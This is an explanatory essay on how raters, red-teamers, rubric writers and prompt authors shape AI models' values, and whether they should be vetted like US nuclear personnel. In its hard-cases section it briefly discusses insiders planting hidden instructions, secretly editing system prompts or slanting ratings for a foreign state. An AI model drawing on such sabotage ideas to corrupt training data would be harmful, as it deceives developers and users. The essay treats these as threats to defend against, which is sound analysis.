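# Vetting and monitoring the people whose judgments shape AI values

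## Who shapes a model's values, and how they are chosen

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two phases. In the first, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but has no settled way of behaving, and will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a first-aid manual. The second, far smaller phase, called fine-tuning or post-training, turns this raw model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. For practical purposes, a model's "values" are what it tends to recommend, refuse, praise or leave unsaid after this second phase.

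Most of the people who shape a model's values are contractors who write, score or attack its answers for pay. A smaller number are employees who decide what to do with the results. AI companies test the contractors mainly for skill. Armed forces, by contrast, check the background, health and habits of people who handle nuclear weapons before granting them access, and keep checking afterward. Whether the people who shape AI models should face something similar depends first on who they are and how much any one of them can affect a model.

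### How a judgment gets into a model

The classic method for training a model on human feedback comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it in three stages (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

In the first stage, raters (also called annotators or labelers) wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The model learned to imitate these demonstrations.

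Next came comparisons. A rater saw a prompt with four to nine answers from the model and ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 records of the form "this answer beat that one". Such records are preference data. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, whose only job is to take in a prompt and an answer and return a number. Training fits the numbers to the rankings through a simple formula. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

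P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Each choice a rater makes changes the scores slightly, and surprising choices change them more. When the gap is 1, a rater who picks B changes it about 2.7 times as much as a rater who picks A. If three raters in four keep preferring A, the gap settles near 1.1.

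The third stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the model toward answers that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version. Raters labeled nothing at this stage, so their opinions influenced the model only through the reward model's predictions of what they would have liked.

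This indirect process passes on raters' mistakes as well as their judgments. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected its own preference data around the same time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that raters often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere. The instructions had warned raters against rewarding falsehoods, but few of them checked. The instructions can also affect the model in unintended ways. OpenAI told its roughly forty raters to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model picked up this preference, which would partly explain why InstructGPT hedged even on easy questions.

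Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find the fault and train it away. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which participants talked with a model, saw two candidate replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then used those choices to train another model to give harmful replies low scores. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the participants set the standard of harm as well as looking for breaches of it.

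Since about 2025, much of the money has gone into rubrics, which are written marking schemes. A computer can check whether a piece of code runs, but no comparable check exists for a legal memo or a poem, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what a good one must contain. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, chief executive of the training-data supplier Mercor, compares the task to writing a professor's rubric for a student essay. He justifies paying some poets $150 an hour by pointing out that they teach the model something once and it can then apply it across billions of users. A rubric's author has more influence per hour of work than a rater who compares two answers, because the rubric can score every answer a model gives to the same task.

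Much of this rubric writing concerns competence and has little to do with values, as with a marking scheme for a spreadsheet. But the two can be hard to separate. Someone writing a rubric for medical advice has to decide when the model should defer to a doctor, and someone writing one for customer service has to decide how frank the model should be.

Companies also write rules for a model directly. A specification or constitution describes in prose how the model should behave, and the company uses it to produce or grade training data. A standing instruction, which engineers call a system prompt, requires no training. The company puts this text ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can be written by very few people. For one of the comparisons in the InstructGPT study, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a request to the older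 GPT-3, and the team used the reward model's scores to choose between their texts. In 2022 such text had a fairly weak effect. Ganguli and colleagues found that a model with a prompt full of well-behaved sample conversations was not significantly harder to provoke than a model without one. Developers have since trained their models hard to follow instructions, so the person who can edit the system prompt now has more influence over the model's behavior.

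### The people and their numbers

The published figures are oldest for raters and red-teamers and newest for the suppliers, and there are few for employees. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the closest view of the current work. It describes the experience of a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took jobs from Mercor.

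| Role | Who engages them | How many | One person's part | Who looks at the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters for InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI, through the freelance site Upwork and the supplier Scale AI | About 40 | 2.5% each, if they shared the work equally | Researchers wrote guidance and answered questions; only one rater judged most comparisons |
| Raters for Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Anthropic, through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk | About 30 regulars, plus occasional workers | About 4% each, on average, for the 20 most prolific | Researchers spot-checked the writing |
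| Red-teamers at Anthropic, 2022 | Anthropic, through the same two sites | 324 | About 1.6% each, on average, for the 50 most active | Participants rated their own success; researchers analyzed the attacks afterward |
| Expert raters and rubric writers, 2026 | Suppliers such as Mercor, on behalf of AI companies | About 30,000 a week at Mercor | Varies; several hundred people worked on Katya's first project | Other workers further down the line |
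| Authors of specifications and standing instructions; other fine-tuning staff | The AI company | Dozens on the 2022 projects | Up to all of it | Colleagues |

The shares in the 2022 rows are larger than "crowdwork" suggests. When people volunteer for piecework, a few of them tend to do most of it. At Anthropic, roughly twenty raters had supplied about 80% of the preference data when the researchers checked, and about fifty red-teamers made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. OpenAI deliberately kept its team small because a small group working full-time is easier to communicate with. An average member of that team would have ranked answers for around 800 prompts, or at least several thousand pairs of answers.

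The best available clue to how many employees were involved is the author lists. The InstructGPT paper lists twenty authors and the Anthropic paper lists thirty-one, so there were about as many researchers as core raters working under them, or somewhat fewer. Author lists are a poor measure of headcount because some authors only advise and some engineers go unnamed. The companies have also grown a great deal since, and they seldom publish how many employees can change a current model's training data, reward or standing instructions.

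Supplying contractors to AI companies has become an industry. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to improve AI companies' models, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people working a second job in the evenings and new graduates with advanced degrees.

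Mercor is the best documented of these firms. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a $20 billion valuation and a network of more than five million experts. In job postings from the same year, Mercor described more than 30,000 experts who together earn over $3 million a day, or roughly $100 each. The smaller figure fits the company's accounts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of The Information's reporting on a Mercor financial document, gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. About two thirds of that went to contractors, an average of some $2.3 million a day, and the business was growing fast. The five million are presumably people who have signed up. If so, fewer than one in a hundred of them is earning at a given moment. A vetting scheme for raters would need to cover the 30,000 and their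 replacements, but the others would not need vetting until they got an offer.

About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products are built on. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company also plans an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. One labor pool therefore supplies data for several competing models, and a contractor with a fixed idea or a bad motive could in principle influence more than one company's data. But contractors may not know whose data they are working on; Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Not knowing the client makes it harder to target a particular company, and also removes any reason to feel loyal to one.

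### What the selection tests measure

OpenAI's procedure for choosing InstructGPT's labelers is still among the most detailed on record. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a sample of text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own flags and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers loosely applied cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags, 75% on the rankings, and a grade of 6 for the written replies.

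Anthropic vetted its raters less, in a process Bai and colleagues call "lightweight". They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they read samples of the writing and kept the raters whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. They did not check the quality of the raters' choices as part of the vetting, and when they looked later, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

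Surveys of the field suggest that neither company was unusual. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists education and excellent English as the usual requirements for raters, and describes InstructGPT's agreement test as a further filter. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that researchers typically screen raters for the necessary skills. It also describes measuring agreement among raters and between raters and experts. Researchers use agreement with experts to decide which raters to keep.

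InstructGPT's tests come closest to examining character, since they cover tact and alertness to harm. But they show that a candidate knows which answers the researchers want, and someone who meant to mislabel data later would need the same knowledge and would pass. Candidates are also being observed, with a job at stake, so even those with bad intentions have good reason to behave. The tests may not be a very strong measure of skill either. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same sources without screening them, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened group. The two groups may have judged different material, so the comparison proves little, but it doesn't suggest that screening made much difference.

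Suppliers have since added identity checks, so it is no longer quite accurate to say that companies check raters only for skill. Katya's application began with a webcam interview by an AI with a man's voice, which asked specific questions about her résumé. The job offer required her to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. An ordinary commercial background check confirms that people are who they say they are and may turn up a criminal record, but it reveals little about whether someone would secretly bias a few hundred comparisons out of conviction or resentment, or for money. Nuclear programs vet people much more thoroughly.

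The pace of hiring also limits what anyone could find out about the people hired. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined it. Her next offer came within days, and it set the introductory call for 45 minutes after she signed the contract, at half past six on a Sunday evening. Mercor could hardly have worked otherwise with its early staff. According to Contrary Research, it had 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India when its annual revenue was running at $50 million. By February 2025 it had helped evaluate more than 468,000 applicants.

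Labs have lost some of their familiarity with raters, and no test has replaced it. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers were in daily contact with their regular raters over the messaging service Slack, where they discussed hard cases and heard about software problems. OpenAI ran a similar chat room. This contact was not vetting, but people who talk every day for months form a view of one another and have some chance of noticing a sudden change in someone's work or mood. It is much harder to get to know a contractor who joins a channel with hundreds of strangers to work for an unnamed client on a project that may end within days.

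### From many raters to a few authors

As the contractor workforce grew, its influence over the most value-laden part of training shrank. The turning point in the published record is *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic. The researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they wrote a list of principles in plain language and had a model do the judging. The model first criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a principle, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. It then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced the raters' choices in the preference data, while the formula for the reward stayed the same.

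By a rough calculation, this gives whoever words the principles much more influence than any one rater had. Anthropic's earlier dataset held about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a rater who reversed one of them changed one part in 44,000. Even a rater who supplied 4% of the total left 96% to others. Someone who rewords one principle may change the result of every comparison in which the model uses it, and no other opinions dilute the change. The engineers who run the process have similar but less visible power. They choose the model that judges, the wording of each question it gets, and the proportions of different kinds of data in the final training.

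AI companies still rely on human labor. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was up 70% on a year earlier. An engineer who trains models writes in Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* that AI companies now use a lot of text generated by other models, but that this text still derives from data people made. Some researchers expect simulated workplaces, in which a model practices a task and the software registers success, to replace part of the human feedback. In 2026, Mercor bought a company that builds them. Replacing human feedback this way would shift influence again, toward whoever decides what counts as success in the simulation.

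This concentration makes each author or engineer matter more than a rater ever did, so a dishonest one could do more damage, but it also leaves far fewer people to vet. They are employees with managers, whereas the raters are strangers on short contracts. Part of what they produce is also unusually easy to inspect. A colleague can read a constitution in an afternoon, and so can the public if the company releases it, whereas nobody is going to reread 44,000 comparisons. The mixing proportions and the wording of the judge's questions are harder to inspect, because a reviewer needs access to the training system and enough expertise to see what a small change would do.

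## What nuclear reliability programs require

The United States screens people for nuclear work under three sets of rules. The Department of Energy, which builds and dismantles warheads, runs the Human Reliability Program. The Department of Defense, which holds the finished weapons, runs the Personnel Reliability Program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules for companies that operate civilian power reactors. Under all three, screening goes well beyond the commercial background check that Mercor's contractors undergo, and it continues for as long as a person has access.

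The Energy Department's program spells out its checks in the most detail. It dates from January 2004, when the original *Human Reliability Program* rule merged two older schemes. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, the government's online text of the current rule, defines reliability as a person's ability "to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations", which covers conduct but not opinions.

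### One person's path through certification

If a contractor wants to hire a technician to take warheads apart at the Pantex plant in Texas, the program automatically covers her post because she would handle nuclear explosives. It also automatically covers posts that give access to large quantities of bomb-grade uranium or plutonium, involve guarding or moving weapons, or reveal weak points in the protection of shipments.

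Site managers can nominate other posts whose holders could cause what the rule calls "unacceptable damage", but they must analyze the risk first. If tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, the site must adopt those controls instead wherever practicable.

The technician cannot start work until an official has certified her. She first needs a Q clearance, which gives her access to Top Secret nuclear information and requires a federal background investigation. She signs releases that let officials collect and share information about her, including medical information. She also takes a course on recognizing and reporting signs of trouble in herself and her colleagues, which she repeats every year. She then goes through four reviews.

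Her supervisor reviews her first, based on personal knowledge. Under the rule, the supervisor should be concerned by arrests, deceit, threats, suicidal behavior, drug or alcohol problems, recurring financial irresponsibility, poor handling of stress, repeated absence, marked changes in mood, or any other unusual conduct that suggests she is unreliable.

A physician and a psychologist then assess her health. They may not proceed until her employer gives them the required analysis of what the job demands. The psychologist gives her a standardized test and an interview. She repeats the interview every year and the test every three years, according to the Department of Energy's guide for employees.

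The third review is a management evaluation, in which an official weighs the supervisor's report, the medical findings and the results of drug and alcohol tests. The technician takes both tests before certification and then at random, at least once every twelve months. She must appear within two hours of being summoned, and failing to appear counts as a refusal. She must not have used a hallucinogen in the previous five years. She may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift, and she is sent home for a day after a confirmed breath-alcohol reading of 0.02%.

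Finally, a personnel security specialist reviews her security file. The certifying official, who is the senior federal manager at the site or someone that manager names, decides whether to certify her. The official can refuse even if the security review is favorable, and a concern that investigators resolved in her favor when granting the clearance can still count against her. Under the eCFR text, officials must resolve any doubt against the candidate. For some posts she must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph (lie-detector) test, whose accuracy scientists have long disputed.

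Officials repeat all four reviews every year. Between reviews, certified staff must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any worrying behavior they see in certified colleagues. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the program's medical staff in person before returning to normal duties.

### Removal and appeal

Suppose a colleague reports that a worker has begun drinking heavily. If the worker's supervisor reasonably believes that she is no longer reliable, the supervisor must take her off these duties at once, bar her from the material areas even with an escort, and notify the program's management within 24 hours. She gets written notice within five business days. The removal is a temporary precaution, not a finding against her, and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay. That protection probably matters a good deal because the program relies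 on people reporting their friends and themselves, which would be much harder if a report cost someone a salary.

Management may reinstate her after looking into the matter. Otherwise the case goes to the certifying official and the site manager, who can reinstate her, require treatment first, or revoke her certification. After a revocation she has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At a hearing she can call and cross-examine witnesses and bring a lawyer at her own expense. She must prove that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify certifying her again, and the judge will not consider evidence that she has reformed since the manager's decision. Either side can then appeal to an Under Secretary of Energy, whose decision is final.

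### The military and civilian counterparts

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) manual, last amended in 2022, sets out similar checks but gives commanders more discretion. The civilian rules are less strict and leave the decisions to the companies that run the reactors.

| Program | Who is covered | What officials check | How often | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
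| Human Reliability Program (Energy) | People with access to nuclear explosives or large quantities of bomb-grade material, and a few others | Clearance, supervisor's view, physical and mental health, drugs and alcohol, security file | Every year; random tests at least yearly; psychological test every third year | Senior federal manager at the site, or a delegate |
| Personnel Reliability Program (Defense) | Missile, submarine and bomber crews, weapon handlers, many guards, holders of launch codes | Clearance, medical and personnel records, personal interview, drugs | New background investigation every five years; continuous observation between | The unit's certifying official, usually a commander |
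| Access and fitness-for-duty rules (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | People with unescorted access to power reactors, and some others | Criminal, credit and work history, psychological assessment, drugs and alcohol, fatigue, observed behavior | Criminal and credit checks at least every five years; random tests equal to 50% of the workforce each year | The company that holds the license |

The Defense Department sorts posts by what their holders could do. People in "critical" posts either have both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, or belong to the chain that passes on launch orders. People in "controlled" posts, such as crane operators and most guards, have access but not the technical knowledge. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification. In its manual, the department tells commanders to keep certified posts to the minimum the mission requires and to review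 the list every year. For people who handle bomb-grade material, the criterion is whether someone "acting alone" could divert it. That criterion would carry over to AI companies fairly easily, since it depends on what one person could do unaided and not on rank or job title.

Military certification also goes further in assessing attitudes. Candidates must show allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The manual describes the decision as an "overall common sense judgment", and a certifying official's loss of confidence in someone is enough to decertify them. That person gets written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official then reviews the case.

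The civilian rules cover a workforce more like the one behind AI models, with permanent employees alongside contractors who come and go. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, draws on about 35 years of test results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. The commission therefore proposes to halve the random testing rate for most employees, to 25% a year, but not for contractors, reactor operators or security staff. It would also let companies escort construction workers, who are on site only briefly, instead of enrolling them in a testing program, as one Georgia plant has done under an exemption since 2019.

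Between 25% and 30% of the drug-testing violations that nuclear plants identify each year are attempts to cheat the test, typically with urine that did not come from the donor's body. Plants also check the laboratories by sending them disguised samples whose correct results are already known, and every year these samples reveal unsatisfactory work, including drugs that a laboratory missed. This check is possible because a drug is either present in a sample or absent. Plants have no equivalent way to test whether a psychologist's interview detects disloyalty.

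The Trump administration wants to loosen both civilian schemes. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the Human Reliability Program rule to expire in five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department withdrew the measure in July after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending then, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

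### How many people lose certification, and why

The Energy Department's program is fairly small. According to a web page that the department's weapons arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had online in 2009, there were more than 9,000 security reviews a year, and the NNSA had over 80% of the certified positions. With one review per person per year, that suggests around 10,000 people.

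The military program was much larger. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiled the Defense Department's annual reports for 1975 to 1990. The program covered 119,625 people in 1975 and 66,510 in 1990, as the arsenal shrank and alarms replaced some of the guards. Commanders decertified 5,128 people, or 4.3%, in 1975. The rate peaked at 5.0% in 1978 and fell to 2.9%, or 1,900 people, by 1990.

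The programs decertified about 66,000 people over the whole period. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of cases, and another 20% involved mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable. Courts-martial, civil convictions or contempt for the law led to 16%, and a poor attitude or lack of motivation to 15%. Alcohol abuse made up about 10% and negligence 8%. Abrams attributes most of the decline after 1981 to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy, which the armed forces introduced that year.

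None of these categories is sabotage, theft or espionage. Some of the people decertified might have gone on to do serious harm, but the figures don't show how many, so the total of 66,000 is not a count of averted dangers. Most of the cases look like the disciplinary and health problems of any large group of young men in uniform.

Abrams infers from the 1990 figure that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. This treats everyone with a poor attitude as unstable and confuses the number of people removed in a year with the number in post at any one time. If commanders take six months on average to notice a problem, 1,900 removals a year imply about 950 such people in post at a given moment. The true total could still be higher than either figure, because the statistics leave out everyone whom commanders never noticed.

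Published costs per person are scarce. The nearest official figure is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate that its 2026 package would save about $45 to $52 million a year, but the package also covers fuel storage and physical security. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit for Congress, reports that reviews in 2014 found the military's reliability programs overly complex and burdensome. Frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more concerned with passing the next inspection than with whether their people were reliable. The services have since simplified their standards and centralized some of the paperwork.

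### One layer among several

Nuclear programs do not rely on screening alone. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president from the Departments of Defense and Energy, covers personnel reliability alongside the safety of the weapon's design, physical security and control over its use. These other protections include fences and guards, coded locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the code, and regular accounting of nuclear material to detect any that is missing.

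The best known of the other layers is the two-person rule, which dates to the late 1950s. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force, studied how an accident or a single disturbed person might set off a nuclear weapon. Their recommendations included coded locks, better screening and a requirement that arming a weapon take more than one person. The armed forces adopted versions of all three over the following years. Under the modern rule, two authorized people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other takes a wrong step.

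Screening and the two-person rule support each other. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly do harm, and pairs formed at random, both members would be willing to do harm in only one pair in 100 million. A rule in the Defense Department's manual helps keep that chance low. Commanders may give someone interim certification while a background investigation is still under way, but they may not put two people with interim certification on the same team.

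This layering makes it very hard to tell how much screening contributes by itself. Suppose that over a decade ten people would try to steal nuclear material, that locks, guards and accounting stop 99 attempts in 100, and that screening would keep out five of the ten. The chance of a decade without a successful theft is about 90% without screening and 95% with it. Screening halves the risk, but there would most likely be no successful theft either way. In real programs, some people who expect to fail screening also never apply, and this effect leaves no trace. The fact that no American warhead has been stolen is therefore good evidence that the whole system works, but weak evidence for any one part of it.

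### Failures among certified staff

Screening has let dangerous people through. Abrams describes a year at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 of about 5,000 servicemen were certified. In January 1989, an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. In July, a fire-control technician, one of the crew members who would carry out an order to launch his submarine's missiles, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August, police arrested a reserve commander with ties to the base for stabbing two people to death. In January 1990, another fire-control technician shot two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk dead, then shot himself. All four men had been certified, and recent reviews had found no reason to decertify them.

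Two of the four men had shown warning signs. The Marine had talked for weeks about killing himself and claimed to be a reincarnated soldier. The second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin. People around them knew some of this, but nobody reported it to their superiors. Better psychological testing might have helped, but the more obvious failure was the lack of the continuous observation on which the program depends. None of the four used a nuclear weapon or, as far as Abrams reports, tried to. The other layers of protection may be the reason, or the men may never have intended to use one.

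In January 2014 the Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests, sometimes by text message. The number implicated rose to more than ninety, about half of the base's launch officers. According to the Air Force, most could have passed honestly but believed that anything short of a perfect score would hurt their careers. A program that screens individuals for bad character is poorly suited to catching this kind of cheating, because the pressure came from the workplace and affected everyone. Such cheating also weakens the two-person rule, because two colleagues who have broken a rule together have good reason not to report each other. The second person therefore adds much less protection than one would calculate by assuming random pairs.

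The drug cases at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming exposed a gap between the military's drug standards for nuclear personnel and its drug testing. In March 2016 the Air Force began investigating 14 airmen, most of them from units that guarded nuclear missiles. Two years later the Associated Press reported that courts-martial had convicted six of using or distributing LSD. The Personnel Reliability Program is especially strict about such drugs, and its manual disqualifies anyone who has ever taken one that can cause flashbacks. But the armed forces had dropped LSD from routine testing in 2006 because almost nobody tested positive. Investigators discovered the ring through one airman's slip on social media. Around this time the Air Force was also moving its guards out of the program and relying on its standards for carrying firearms instead, so the failure may belong partly to those standards.

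### Why screening is workable in nuclear work

Nuclear programs can screen people this intensively partly because they apply the screening to a small share of posts, about one serviceman in five at Bangor. But the number of people to screen is not the main obstacle to copying these programs, since the military program once covered almost 120,000 people, four times the 30,000 or so experts who work through Mercor in a given week.

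Time is a bigger difference. A rater's project, like Katya's, can be over within days, but a background investigation takes months, and a yearly review works only if the person is still there in a year. Supervisors and colleagues can notice a change in someone's behavior only if they knew what that person was like before. The Defense Department treats even ordinary gaps in observation as a problem. When a certified reservist has gone unobserved, the responsible official must compensate with extra interviews, record checks or drug tests.

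By 1991 the military program accepted only US citizens or nationals, and a Q clearance normally requires citizenship, so investigators can consult American police, court and credit records. Certified staff also work at known sites, where a supervisor can smell alcohol on someone's breath. AI companies, by contrast, recruit raters from many countries, and the raters work from home.

Most importantly, everyone agrees on what nuclear reliability programs are meant to prevent. The Energy Department defines unacceptable damage in one sentence, which covers a nuclear detonation, the explosion or burning of a weapon's conventional explosives, the theft or misuse of bomb-grade material, and an interruption of weapons work serious enough to affect national security. A manager can use that definition to work out which posts need certification, and a physician can use it to judge whether a particular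 illness matters in a particular job. A company that wanted to do the same for the people who train a model would first have to write its own definition. It could easily include leaking the model's files or planting a hidden instruction. Ranking one answer above another for bad reasons would be much harder to define, because two honest raters often disagree about the same pair.

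## Reliability, loyalty, skill and honest disagreement

Before a company screens the people who train a model, it must decide what it is looking for. "Trustworthy" can refer to at least four qualities, and a person may have only some of them.

Reliability means behaving steadily and following the rules, which is roughly what the Energy Department's nuclear program certifies. A reliable rater reads both answers, applies the guideline and speaks up when it doesn't fit. Loyalty means having no conflicting allegiance, such as a secret arrangement with a rival company or a foreign government. Skill is the ability to judge an answer well. Agreement with the employer's values means sharing its opinions about what a model should say.

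Official lists of what makes a person trustworthy usually include reliability, loyalty and skill, but not agreement. Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which still guides decisions on access to classified US information, names loyalty, reliability and "freedom from conflicting allegiances" as separate requirements. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, divides trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. The military's requirement of a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" is closer to a test of opinion, but it concerns willingness to do the job.

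Martin and Mercer worry that the gig workers who fine-tune models have ethical values that are "largely unknown". Knowing those values would tell us less than it seems, because a rater's opinions, whether eccentric or conventional, don't reliably show whether they have read the guideline or follow it.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Reliability | Loyalty | Skill | Agreement with employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
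| A rater rejects the guideline and rates by conscience | Fails if she hides it | Intact | Intact | Lacking |
| A rater lets a chatbot do the work | Fails | Intact | Unknown | Unknown |
| A rater takes a foreign state's money to slant his ratings | Fails, but looks perfect | Fails | Intact | Easy to fake |
| An engineer secretly changes a model's instructions out of political conviction | Fails | Usually intact | Intact | Lacking on this point |
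| A red-teamer publishes a finding that the company suppressed | Fails if she promised secrecy | Depends on whom she owes it to | Intact | Lacking on this point |

Raters who object to a guideline on moral grounds are the hardest to classify. Suppose the guideline tells a rater to prefer answers that avoid taking sides on abortion, but she thinks this is cowardly and always picks the franker answer. If she tells her project lead and asks for other work, she has behaved reliably. If she says nothing, the company can fairly complain that she hid what she was doing, whatever it thinks of her opinion. But that complaint only holds if there was a rule. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined for its red-teamers in 2022, so a participant who followed her conscience was doing the job.

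A rater who pastes his tasks into a chatbot gives the company another model's judgment instead of the human judgment it is paying for. He may have nothing against the company, and testing his opinions or searching for foreign contacts would not identify him.

A foreign agent can be punctual, careful and expert. He will also give the approved answers about his views, since he has more reason than anyone to prepare them. Screening for agreement would therefore tend to reject people who disagree openly and admit the agent. Foreign money doesn't prove harm either, since someone employed by a state university abroad might rate answers honestly as a side job.

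The engineer broke the rule by skipping approval. A colleague who made the same edit without approval to reduce complaints would have broken the same rule. If a manager had approved the political edit, a reliability check would have found nothing wrong, even though the model would have changed just as much.

Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and they list leaking as one of the things insiders do. The red-teamer fits that definition if she breaks a confidentiality agreement and damages the company's reputation. Yet if the suppressed finding reveals a danger to users, publishing it may prevent more harm than it causes. Nuclear programs rarely have to decide whose harm counts, but a company's interests can conflict with its users'. A company that designs its own screening will probably design it to protect itself.

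### How much honest raters differ

Honest raters often disagree, so persistent disagreement is weak grounds for suspicion. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to judge how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were, then measured the raters' beliefs with questionnaires. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist. The correlation was −0.57 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), so belief scores statistically account for about a third of the variation between raters. The correlation for conservatism was −0.44.

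Conservative raters tended to rate vulgar posts, and posts in African American English, as more offensive, so they were not simply more lenient. Race by itself mattered less than belief. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, as in ordinary data collection. The link with racist beliefs appeared again, but several other links were not statistically significant.

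People also disagree about which chatbots give the best answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers without any guideline on what a good answer was. The ranking of the models depended on who did the scoring. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. Not all of this disagreement reflects values, since participants also cared about length, layout and whether the model refused to answer.

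Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested values more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveying 15,000 people selected to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to everyday requests. Two expressed opposite values, such as tradition and secular reasoning, one balanced the two, and one was a model's default. Preferences varied widely within every country. However, the English answers of 21 leading models clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The researchers designed the options to bring out such differences, so raters would probably disagree less over a typical batch of work.

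These differences can carry over into a trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to gender-related prompts. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models separately on different groups' ratings. Women's ratings produced less toxic models than men's, and liberals' ratings produced models that scored higher on emotional awareness than conservatives'. The gaps were only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the toxicity gap was roughly a seventh of the improvement from fine-tuning on everyone's ratings.

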